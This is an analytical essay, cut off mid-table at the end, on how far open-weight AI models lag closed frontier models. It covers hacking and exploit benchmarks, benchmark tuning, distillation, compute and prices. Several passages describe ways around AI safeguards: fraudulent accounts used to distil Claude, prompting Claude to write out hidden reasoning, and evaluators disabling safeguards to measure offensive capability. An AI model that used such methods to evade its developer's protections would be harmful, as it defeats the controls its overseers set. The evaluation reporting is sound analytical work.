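The same difficulty with finishing appeared on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and gives credit for partial progress towards a working exploit. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, whereas the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar pattern. K3 was much more reliable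 on long challenges than GLM-5.2, which had solved none in the suite, but on a harder set K3 made progress without producing any verified solutions.

Open-weight models were closer to the frontier at finding and investigating flaws than at building exploits. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at both tasks. The weakness in building exploits didn't last long. By the end of October, GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

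The newest result comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, which compares the two models on three new simulated networks with better defences. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the lag was about four months if measured to the start of Moonshot's API sales, or five if measured to the release of the weights. AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held". Neither model completed the hardest network. On another, K3.1 Pro succeeded in three runs out of ten and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten runs are too few to rank the models, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 65% for K3.1 Pro and 3% to 56% for Mythos 5. Moonshot had also deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before the release, so it could probably have released a model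 that was better at hacking.

### Is hacking a special weakness?

Epoch's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind on cybersecurity than they are in general. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index built for cybersecurity. The best open-weight model on it in October 2026, GLM-5.3, matched the score that the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. That lag is two or three months longer than the general one Epoch AI measured in the spring, though the estimate came out before K3.1 Pro.

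The technology site The Decoder offers a possible reason. If Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, their training data will lack whatever the American models' safety filters block, including detailed help with exploits. Neither institute endorsed this hypothesis, which is the site's own.

By contrast, hacking was one of GLM-5.2's stronger areas in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The assessment puts the model's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, which is six months older. Epoch and CAISI used different tests and mostly different models, so it isn't clear that open-weight models have a particular problem with security work.

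CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and the closed models on tests in four fields. Seven of the nine appear here, with scores in per cent:

| Kind of work | Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced school mathematics | SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 |
| Graduate-level science questions | GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Science olympiad problems | FrontierScience | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
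| Fixing reported software bugs | SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting a program in another language | PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Security puzzles | CTF Archive Diamond | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Developing exploits | ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 is about level with the closed models on exam questions and well behind at building and breaking software. The mathematics row is a weak comparison because all three models score close to 100%.

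### Office work, long documents and furniture

Outside security, much of the evidence comes from the models' own developers. In Mozilla's September 2026 report, Kimi K3 nearly matches GPT-5.6 Sol on command-line tasks, scoring 88.3% to Sol's 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. K3 scores higher on tests of writing programs, handling spreadsheets and researching the web. It scores lower than Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test built from real software-engineering tickets, with 81.2% to Fable's 86.6%.

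Mozilla labels this comparison "mostly vendor-run", and these agent scores appear to be Moonshot's own. The tie on Terminal-Bench 2.1 may also be partly due to an easy test, since K3.1 Pro, a better model than K3, scores only 65.7% on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0. One of K3's strongest results is independent of Moonshot, though. Developers voting blind on Arena ranked it first for building website interfaces, and it led in six of seven categories.

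K3's largest deficit in Mozilla's comparison was in professional knowledge work. On GDPval-AA v2, a test that Artificial Analysis runs, Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points, the chess-style units that Arena also uses. A lead of 92 points gives an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 0.63

so K3 would lose about 63% of head-to-head comparisons and win 37%. For many buyers that would be tolerable at a lower price, but it is a much clearer defeat than half a point on Terminal-Bench.

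The gap was even larger on long documents. In a test with several facts hidden in a text of one million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved 89% of them and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. Neither was the best model of its kind by September, so the gap may reflect DeepSeek's limits more than those of open-weight models in general.

Epoch AI found a long lag in a quite different skill, visual and spatial reasoning. Its test, published in September 2026, uses 60 photographs from the assembly of three pieces of IKEA furniture. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. If each photograph counts as one question, chance alone would typically move a score by about five points, or roughly one month of progress at that rate. Photographs of the same piece of furniture are likely to resemble each other, which makes the estimated lag even less certain.

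### Does the gap widen with longer tasks?

Many of these results suggest that open-weight models fall further behind as tasks get longer and combine more skills. But a score gap can grow with task length even when the lag behind the frontier doesn't.

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons and found open-weight models about 4.4 months behind, which means that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Suppose the best closed model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, so that the best open-weight model's horizon is 6.9 hours. Suppose also that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, which is close to what METR measured for Kimi K2. The expected success rates are then:

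| Length of task | Closed model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 92% | 87% |
| 9 hours | 57% | 43% |
| 100 hours | 11% | 6% |

The gap grows from five points to 14, then shrinks because both models fail at most of the longest tasks. But the lag is 4.4 months in every row. A large deficit on a nine-hour task is therefore not evidence of a special weakness at long work, which would require a longer lag on long tasks than on short ones.

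AISI's July study found that GLM-5.2's lag rose from four months on the narrow tasks to nearly seven on the network, and V4-Pro's from five to at least seven. Difficulty alone can't easily explain the increase, since GLM-5.2 was no further behind on expert tasks than on beginner ones.

Later results fit the idea less well. K3.1 Pro was only four or five months behind on AISI's new networks, which is close to the general lag. Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months for time horizons is also typical, although the trend line rests on the few open-weight models METR has measured. The lag was seven months on the furniture test, which doesn't seem to require a long chain of actions.

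Long tasks were probably a real weakness of the open-weight models of spring 2026, and Moonshot seems to have fixed much of it by the autumn. The evidence on breadth is weaker. GDPval-AA covers a wide range of professional work, but we can't tell from K3's 92-point deficit how many months earlier a closed model reached K3's level.

### Tuning to benchmarks

Another explanation is that open-weight models do worst on tasks their developers couldn't prepare for. That would explain why *How far behind are open models* found a lag nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. The authors suggest that developers of open-weight models don't fully filter test questions out of their training data, tune their training to raise benchmark scores, or both. Even private tests resemble the public ones that developers practise on, so the authors suspect that the lag on real work is longer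 still. They also speculate that large closed developers have more business customers and more varied data, and care relatively less about benchmark scores.

CAISI's two software tests look like a good check. SWE-Bench Verified uses problems from popular open-source projects that anyone can read, while CAISI wrote PortBench itself and keeps it private. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and 36 on the private one. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

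Percentage-point gaps can mislead when scores are near the top of a scale, so it helps to compare the odds of success. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and five times on the private one. For Mythos Preview, the ratios were 2.8 and 5.6. For Opus 4.8, the ratio was about 2.2 on both tests, so GLM-5.2 was no further behind that model on the private test than on the public one. PortBench supports the tuning explanation, but rewriting a whole program is also a bigger job than fixing one bug, so the results can't separate the effect of unfamiliar tasks from that of larger ones.

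Some private benchmarks may exaggerate the lag. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts that promise not to store data, and a faulty host lowers the score. Closed developers have also had advantages on private benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath, a private set of hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. GLM-5.2 still trailed by a large margin on PortBench, so faulty hosting is unlikely to explain most of the lag on private benchmarks.

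### Prompts and harnesses

How an evaluator sets up a model can create or remove a small gap. GLM-5.2 matched the closed models in mathematics only when CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without that prompt, its scores were 5 to 10% lower, so an evaluator who gave every model the same plain prompt would have reported a clear gap.

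AISI thinks its July set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models. But when it ran its full set of 96 narrow tasks with a larger budget of 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

Harness differences are harder to rule out, especially on public leaderboards. Terminal-Bench accepts results from different harnesses, so its scores partly measure the software around the model. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models ran in the same harness in AISI's December test. That makes the comparison cleaner, though a shared harness can still suit one model better than another.

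A comment under *How far behind are open models* compares two sets of scores on ARC-AGI-2, a collection of short abstract puzzles, and suggests how much the test set-up can matter. CAISI measured Opus 4.6 at 63% and GPT-5.5 at 79%, while the benchmark's organisers got about 69% and 85%. In CAISI's runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46%, 17 points below Opus 4.6. A six-point shift from the set-up would explain about a third of that gap.

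In the security tests, the institutes also switched off the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI place around their public models, because they wanted to measure the most that each model could do. Customers can't switch these safeguards off, so a security team that rents the public version will meet refusals on some of this work and may see a smaller gap than the institutes measured.

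## How do open-weight developers catch up, and what keeps closed developers ahead?

The developers of the best open-weight models have a fraction of their American rivals' computing power, but they usually match a closed model within about six months because repeating a result is much cheaper than getting it first. The closed developers' advantage in hardware is harder to copy, and in 2026 at least one of them, OpenAI, began improving the first stage of training much faster than before.

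### Knowing that it works

A closed developer trying a new method doesn't know whether it will work. Once it releases a model that clearly does, its rivals know that the method is worth pursuing and roughly what to try. DeepSeek got this kind of signal from OpenAI's o1-preview a few months before it released R1. Cloutier and colleagues expect no method to stay secret for ever.

Performance figures alone can help competitors. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of how well its models predict text. Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. They can also learn from it that big gains in the first stage of training were still available in 2026, which they might reasonably have doubted.

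Followers learn the details of new methods from papers and from researchers who change jobs. DeepSeek published a paper on how it trained R1, and open-weight developers tend to describe their methods more fully than closed ones, so they learn from each other as well as from the leaders. Researchers who change jobs also know which experiments failed, which papers rarely mention. But the leaders have the advantage in hiring. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution argues in *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, that American developers' higher revenue lets them attract many of the best engineers. Many of these engineers come from China, drawn by the pay, colleagues and greater computing power.

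### Large models that use a small part of themselves

Most of the largest open-weight models save computation by using a mixture of experts. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter helps to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the biggest blocks in its layers with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small gate scores the experts, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. Training adjusts the gate along with the experts, so nobody has to decide in advance what each expert is for.

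Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. The hardware still has to hold all 2.8 trillion, because the next token may need different experts. K3.1 Pro therefore needs as much memory as a dense model of the same size, but only about one twenty-seventh of the arithmetic.

Using only some of a model's parameters for each token also reduces the computation needed for training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations (single additions or multiplications) per active parameter per token. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which has 22 billion active parameters out of 235 billion, took 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. By the rule of thumb, that is enough for about 36 trillion tokens. A dense model with 235 billion parameters would have needed almost eleven times as many operations for the same text. It would probably also have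 been a better model, so the saving at equal quality is smaller than elevenfold.

Leaders can use the same technique, and may gain more from it. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements increase efficiency more in larger training runs. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture of experts makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If real improvements behave like this, a follower with a smaller budget gains less from the same published idea.

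### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer that wants its model to get better at fixing software might collect many bugs, send each one to the teacher through an API and save the full responses, including requests to use tools. It runs the proposed fixes and discards those that fail the tests. Then it trains the student to predict the remaining responses token by token, much as it earlier trained the model to predict web pages. The student learns a way of working that the teacher's developer may have needed many experiments to produce.

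A teacher model also helps with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to the good attempts. This requires tasks and a way to grade the attempts, and a strong model can provide both. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes Chinese developers using Claude for each purpose.

The student's developer sees only what the API returns. That usually excludes the probabilities the teacher assigned to other possible words, and closed developers often hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek worked around the hidden reasoning by showing Claude a finished answer and asking it to write out reasoning that could have led there.

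Much distillation is uncontroversial. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method", and developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anyone can also distil an open-weight model if its licence allows it, as the MIT licence does. The dispute is about distilling closed models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it says that the Chinese developers broke these restrictions and its terms of service. Its complaint is about broken terms and false accounts rather than theft of the model, because a distiller never obtains the teacher's weights.

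### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI wrote to the US House committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026. A Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026) quotes the company accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. OpenAI also said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" for getting past its defences.

Anthropic published its own accusation eleven days later, with figures. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three companies:

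| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, rewriting politically sensitive replies |

DeepSeek, the most often accused of the three, accounts for about 1% of the total. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It attributes traffic to Moonshot partly by matching technical details of the requests to the public profiles of senior staff there.

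These details are specific, and Anthropic says other companies corroborated some of them, but readers can't check the attribution from the statement. Anthropic competes with all three companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

In written testimony to the same House committee in April 2026, Mahmood noted that Google and xAI had made similar accusations. Mahmood called R1 the first highly publicised case of a distillation attack and cited DeepSeek's paper as describing the use of external data to improve R1. That is weak evidence of an attack, because external data can include ordinary web pages. Many chatbot answers have appeared on the web since 2023, so a developer can absorb some of a rival's outputs without sending the rival a prompt.

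### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation?

The exchanges contain little text compared with a full training set. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would total 130 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the 36 trillion in the Qwen3 example, and DeepSeek's would total 1.5 billion. Nobody could build a strong general model from so little text, so distillation on this scale must have improved models that developers had built largely by other means. It could still have helped a lot, because good examples of long agent work are scarce.

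A regression gives a rough ceiling on distillation's contribution. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Each began as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Ivanov measured how well the base models predicted new text and estimated that, if they had stayed equally good at it, the finished models' ECI scores would still have risen by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the open-weight frontier's overall rise of 13.3 points a year.

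Those 6.9 points include every gain made after base-model training, whether from distillation, better reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. If distillation works mainly at that stage, it explains at most about half of open-weight progress, and less if the other methods contributed. That upper limit could be too low, because developers can also mix a teacher model's answers into the base model's training data.

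DeepSeek's researchers appear to rate distillation highly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a report by The Information about internal discussions at the company in October 2026. The researchers estimated that the best Chinese models were about three to six months behind the best American ones, and that the gap could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible. Taken literally, this means distillation saves Chinese developers three to six months. The researchers should know better than most, but their forecast was informal and reached the public second-hand.

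ASIS International reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in an April 2026 memo that distillers could release products that only appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks. Open-weight models' longer lag on private tests is consistent with that warning, but ordinary tuning to public tests could also explain it.

The next year may provide better evidence of how much distillation matters. Parekh reports that Anthropic and OpenAI began policing it much more aggressively in September 2026. According to Chinese researchers, both companies' newest models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. If distillation matters as much as DeepSeek's researchers think, Chinese models that begin training after September should fall further behind. K3.1 Pro is a poor test because it went on sale in October, so Moonshot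 probably collected much of its training data before the crackdown.

### A tenth of the training compute

Epoch AI estimates how many operations went into training many of the models on its capability index. The table gives these in trillions of trillions:

| Model | Released | Weights | Training operations | ECI score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 21 | 126.0 |
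| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 33 | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 500 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 66 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 | 148.2 |

GPT-5 took about eleven times as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5 (66 ÷ 5.8 ≈ 11.4), which came out less than six months later and scored only slightly lower. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, so the ratio is uncertain, but even if that figure is double the true value, GPT-5 used several times as much compute as K2.5.

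More compute doesn't reliably produce a better model. Training K2.5 took just over a quarter as many operations as training GPT-4, yet K2.5 scored 22 points higher. Grok 4 took an estimated 86 times as many operations as K2.5 and scored slightly lower. Better methods and data made up for K2.5's smaller amount of compute. A developer that starts later can use newer methods from the beginning, so it can match an older model with much less hardware.

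But these figures cover only the training of the finished model. They leave out failed runs, the small experiments before a large run, and the computing needed to serve customers. The leaders' advantage is probably larger in these areas, because they have to find the methods that followers later copy.

### Huawei's chips and the view from a satellite

China's access to hardware depends increasingly on Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on satellite images to work out how much heat the buildings could shed, and hence how much power the servers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips filled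 the buildings.

The result was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these equal about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Of the other Chinese sites that Epoch AI reviewed closely, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Horinger will probably remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

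Even so, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could repeat GPT-5's estimated training run in about 24 days if they all worked on it at 40% of full speed. This assumes that an H100 at full speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. Huawei's chips might do worse than 40% in practice, and the site has other users. Hardware probably doesn't stop Chinese developers from repeating a frontier run from 2025, but it does limit how many ideas they can test and how large the next run can be.

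Estimates of the national gap vary because they measure different things. Wang says the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare the two companies' current output and find that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. China's existing capacity includes many Nvidia chips, so the national gap is likely to grow if China can't get more of them and has to rely on Huawei.

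That now looks likely. Parekh reports that on 17 November Nvidia announced a halt to all sales to China. Two days later, a US rule began requiring data centres in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, to get a licence if they host advanced chips for Chinese users. Existing sites have 90 days to get one. Moonshot is especially exposed, because most of its Nvidia computing came from data centres outside China and was vital to training Kimi K3. It has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia.

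Huawei's chips can replace some of Nvidia's. DeepSeek says that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's December 2026 report *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. But a developer that can use Huawei's chips for inference may still prefer Nvidia's for training its next model.

### When does the lag stay the same?

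An open-weight developer doesn't have to draw level with the leader to keep the lag constant. It has to improve as fast as the leader does, starting from a lower level. If the leader's score rises by g points a year and the follower's by f, then

lag = (leader's score − follower's score) / g

and every year the lag changes by 1 − f/g years. It stays constant when f equals g, grows when the follower is slower and shrinks when it is faster.

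Ivanov's post cites Epoch's trend of 16.6 ECI points a year for the whole frontier and finds 13.3 for open-weight reasoning models. With the average gap of 8 points in early 2026, the formula gives a lag of just under six months, in line with Epoch's stricter estimate. At these rates, the lag would grow by about 2.4 months a year. If open-weight models improved by 14.9 points a year, the top of Ivanov's 90% interval, it would grow by 1.2 months a year. The smaller figure seems more plausible, because the average score gap in early 2026 was only about one point larger than in 2023 to 2025.

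Open-weight developers have had to improve faster to stay this close to the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. If open-weight developers had kept improving at the old pace, they would have fallen almost six months further behind every year.

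When the leader suddenly speeds up, the lag does not change immediately, because the follower is still passing through levels that the leader reached at its old speed. The lag grows only after the follower reaches the level at which the leader sped up.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, and it produces the base model. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI's record lists this loss as log-perplexity.

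According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the figures in Pachocki's post include about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra and Denain (2026), covers 13 models, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

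The record has weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, partly because recent models train more on code. Ivanov's results weaken that last concern, because open-weight models gave much the same result on code and on ordinary web text.

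Loss also doesn't reflect the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December and stressed that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

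OpenAI's base models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of its progress came from training after pretraining. This may have helped open-weight models catch up during the same period. Their developers can use distillation, training on a stronger model's answers, to imitate its reasoning and agent skills, but copying a better base model this way is much harder. If the leaders' gains now come more from pretraining, distillation should help open-weight developers less and a shortage of chips should hurt them more.

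How long the faster improvement lasts depends on its cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and used two years of accumulated research and spare hardware all at once. If so, the gap might widen once and then stabilise.

Alternatively, AI itself may be speeding up the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of research, although a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it later. Parrack argues that computing power then becomes more valuable, because a developer can use it to run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. Followers can use AI researchers too, but they have fewer chips to run them on and no access to the leaders' unreleased models. The lag would therefore grow for as long as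 AI kept speeding up research in this way.

So far, the public figures don't show the lag growing. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in spring 2026, and by November Moonshot had passed the level of the closed models released that spring, so the acceleration should have started to affect the lag. Yet by Raschka's count, K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at release than K3 had been. That comparison covers only publicly available models. OpenAI's record also includes an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so the gap between the best downloadable model and the best one inside a closed lab may already be growing.

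## How fast is the price of a given level of ability falling?

When an open-weight developer matches the ability of an older closed model, it usually charges less. Closed developers also undercut their own older models. OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. Eleven weeks later it released GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 and $6. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares the two on 23 benchmarks. Luna does better on nine, including seven of the ten that cover agent and professional work. At the end of July OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

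Fourteen weeks after GPT-5.5 came out, customers could buy Luna, a roughly similar model, for a twenty-fifth of the price per token. How similar the two models are depends on the test. On recalling details from long documents, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%. Estimates of how fast prices are falling therefore depend heavily on how researchers hold ability fixed.

### The cost of running a benchmark

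*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) holds benchmark scores fixed and measures the cost of running the whole benchmark rather than the price per token. A model that costs half as much per token but uses four times as many tokens is more expensive to use.

The paper's prices come from Artificial Analysis web pages that the Internet Archive saved between April 2024 and November 2025. Each model's price is the lowest that any host charged. The scores and the number of tokens each model used come from Epoch AI's records. The largest sample, for the science questions in GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. The smallest, for the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, has 21 prices for 19 models. The third benchmark is a mock version of AIME, a school mathematics competition.

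For each benchmark they fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + ε

where t is the date in years and ε is whatever the equation fails to explain. The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. β₁ shows how much more a higher score costs on a given date, and β₂ shows how the price of an unchanged score moves over time. For GPQA Diamond, β₂ works out at about −1.67. Each year's price is therefore e^(−1.67) ≈ 0.19 times the previous year's, a 5.3-fold fall.

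The main results leave out any model that an earlier model beats on both price and score. Suppose a model scores 60% for $2. A later model that scores 58% for $3 drops out, because no sensible buyer would choose it. One that scores 58% for $1 stays in, and so does one that scores 70% for $5. The table shows how many times prices fell per year, with 90% confidence intervals:

| Benchmark | Models included | All models | Open-weight models |
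| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | Unbeaten only | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) |
| GPQA Diamond | Every model | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) | 1.2 (0.6 to 2.4) |
| Mock AIME | Unbeaten only | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) |
| Mock AIME | Every model | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) | 2.7 (1.4 to 5.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Unbeaten only | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models |
| SWE-bench Verified | Every model | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) | too few models |

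The study's headline figure of 5 to 10 times a year comes from the "unbeaten only" rows. For software engineering, the interval includes the possibility of no fall at all. The "unbeaten only" filter reflects the choices of a careful buyer, but it favours a falling trend, because a later model is included only if it is cheaper or better than earlier ones. Without the filter, the estimated price of open-weight models on GPQA Diamond hardly falls.

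Prices also fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. In the top band of GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 in the bottom band.

### Separating better technology from smaller margins

A price can fall because the model needs less computation, because hardware gets cheaper or because the seller accepts a smaller profit. Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models to separate these causes. Competition among hosts should already keep open-weight prices near the cost of running the models, so any further fall should reflect a drop in that cost. If prices fall faster when closed models are included, the researchers attribute the difference to shrinking profit margins.

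They assume that hardware costs fall 30% a year, which is a factor of 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. Dividing the open-weight figure of 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2 for algorithmic progress, which here means every improvement other than cheaper hardware. The total fall on GPQA Diamond then splits into algorithms, hardware and competition:

5.3 ≈ 3.2 × 1.43 × 1.15

On the mathematics benchmark, the same calculation gives 11.7 ≈ 3.3 × 1.43 × 2.5. The two estimates of algorithmic progress are close, at about three times a year, but the estimates of competition differ widely. The hardware factor of 1.43 may be slightly too high, since the title of the cited Epoch analysis gives the improvement in performance per dollar as 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the estimate of algorithmic progress to about 3.5 times a year.

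The confidence intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap too much to establish that margins shrank. The extra fall in price could also have a technical cause. In the middle band of GPQA Diamond scores, the lowest price among all models, including closed ones, dropped suddenly, and open-weight prices didn't follow. Gundlach and colleagues suspect competition, but the same drop would have occurred if a closed developer had learned to build better small models.

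### Do open-weight prices follow costs?

*How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, relies on the cheapest host charging roughly what it costs to run the model. A reader of an earlier version cautioned that hosts may set prices for customers who want fast replies, although slower service would cost less, and that small hosts may keep prices above cost to signal quality. The researchers agreed with the first point and hoped that choosing the cheapest host would reduce the problem.

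Later measurements support the first doubt more than the second. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared competing hosts of six open-weight models on the same tasks. Prices for the same model differed by a factor of up to 8.8. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, with a median rank correlation of −0.61 between price and waiting time, but price had almost no relation to accuracy (+0.05) or availability (0.00). Much of the price difference therefore seems to reflect speed.

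In five of 18 combinations of model and task, however, the cheapest host's accuracy was more than five points below the best host's. Gundlach and colleagues pair the lowest price with a score that Epoch recorded, possibly on another host, so some of those scores may never have been available at the prices paired with them.

The lowest price can also be a promotion. In mid-August 2026 DeepSeek sold its V4-Pro model for $0.18 per million tokens, input and output blended, according to Artificial Analysis. The next cheapest host charged $0.59, and the most expensive charged 10.9 times as much as DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have had lower costs, but it was still charging a rate introduced as a 75% discount. If the trend is measured using the cheapest host, that discount is counted as technical progress.

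### Which models are the best value?

In November 2025, open-weight models made up most of the cheap and middle parts of the price-performance frontier on GPQA Diamond. This frontier is the set of models that no other model beats on both price and score. Closed models made up most of the expensive end, where error rates were lowest. A buyer who could accept a few more mistakes would usually have chosen an open-weight model.

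Closed developers have since competed much harder at the cheap end. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, collected list prices in September 2026. A selection, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Weights | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
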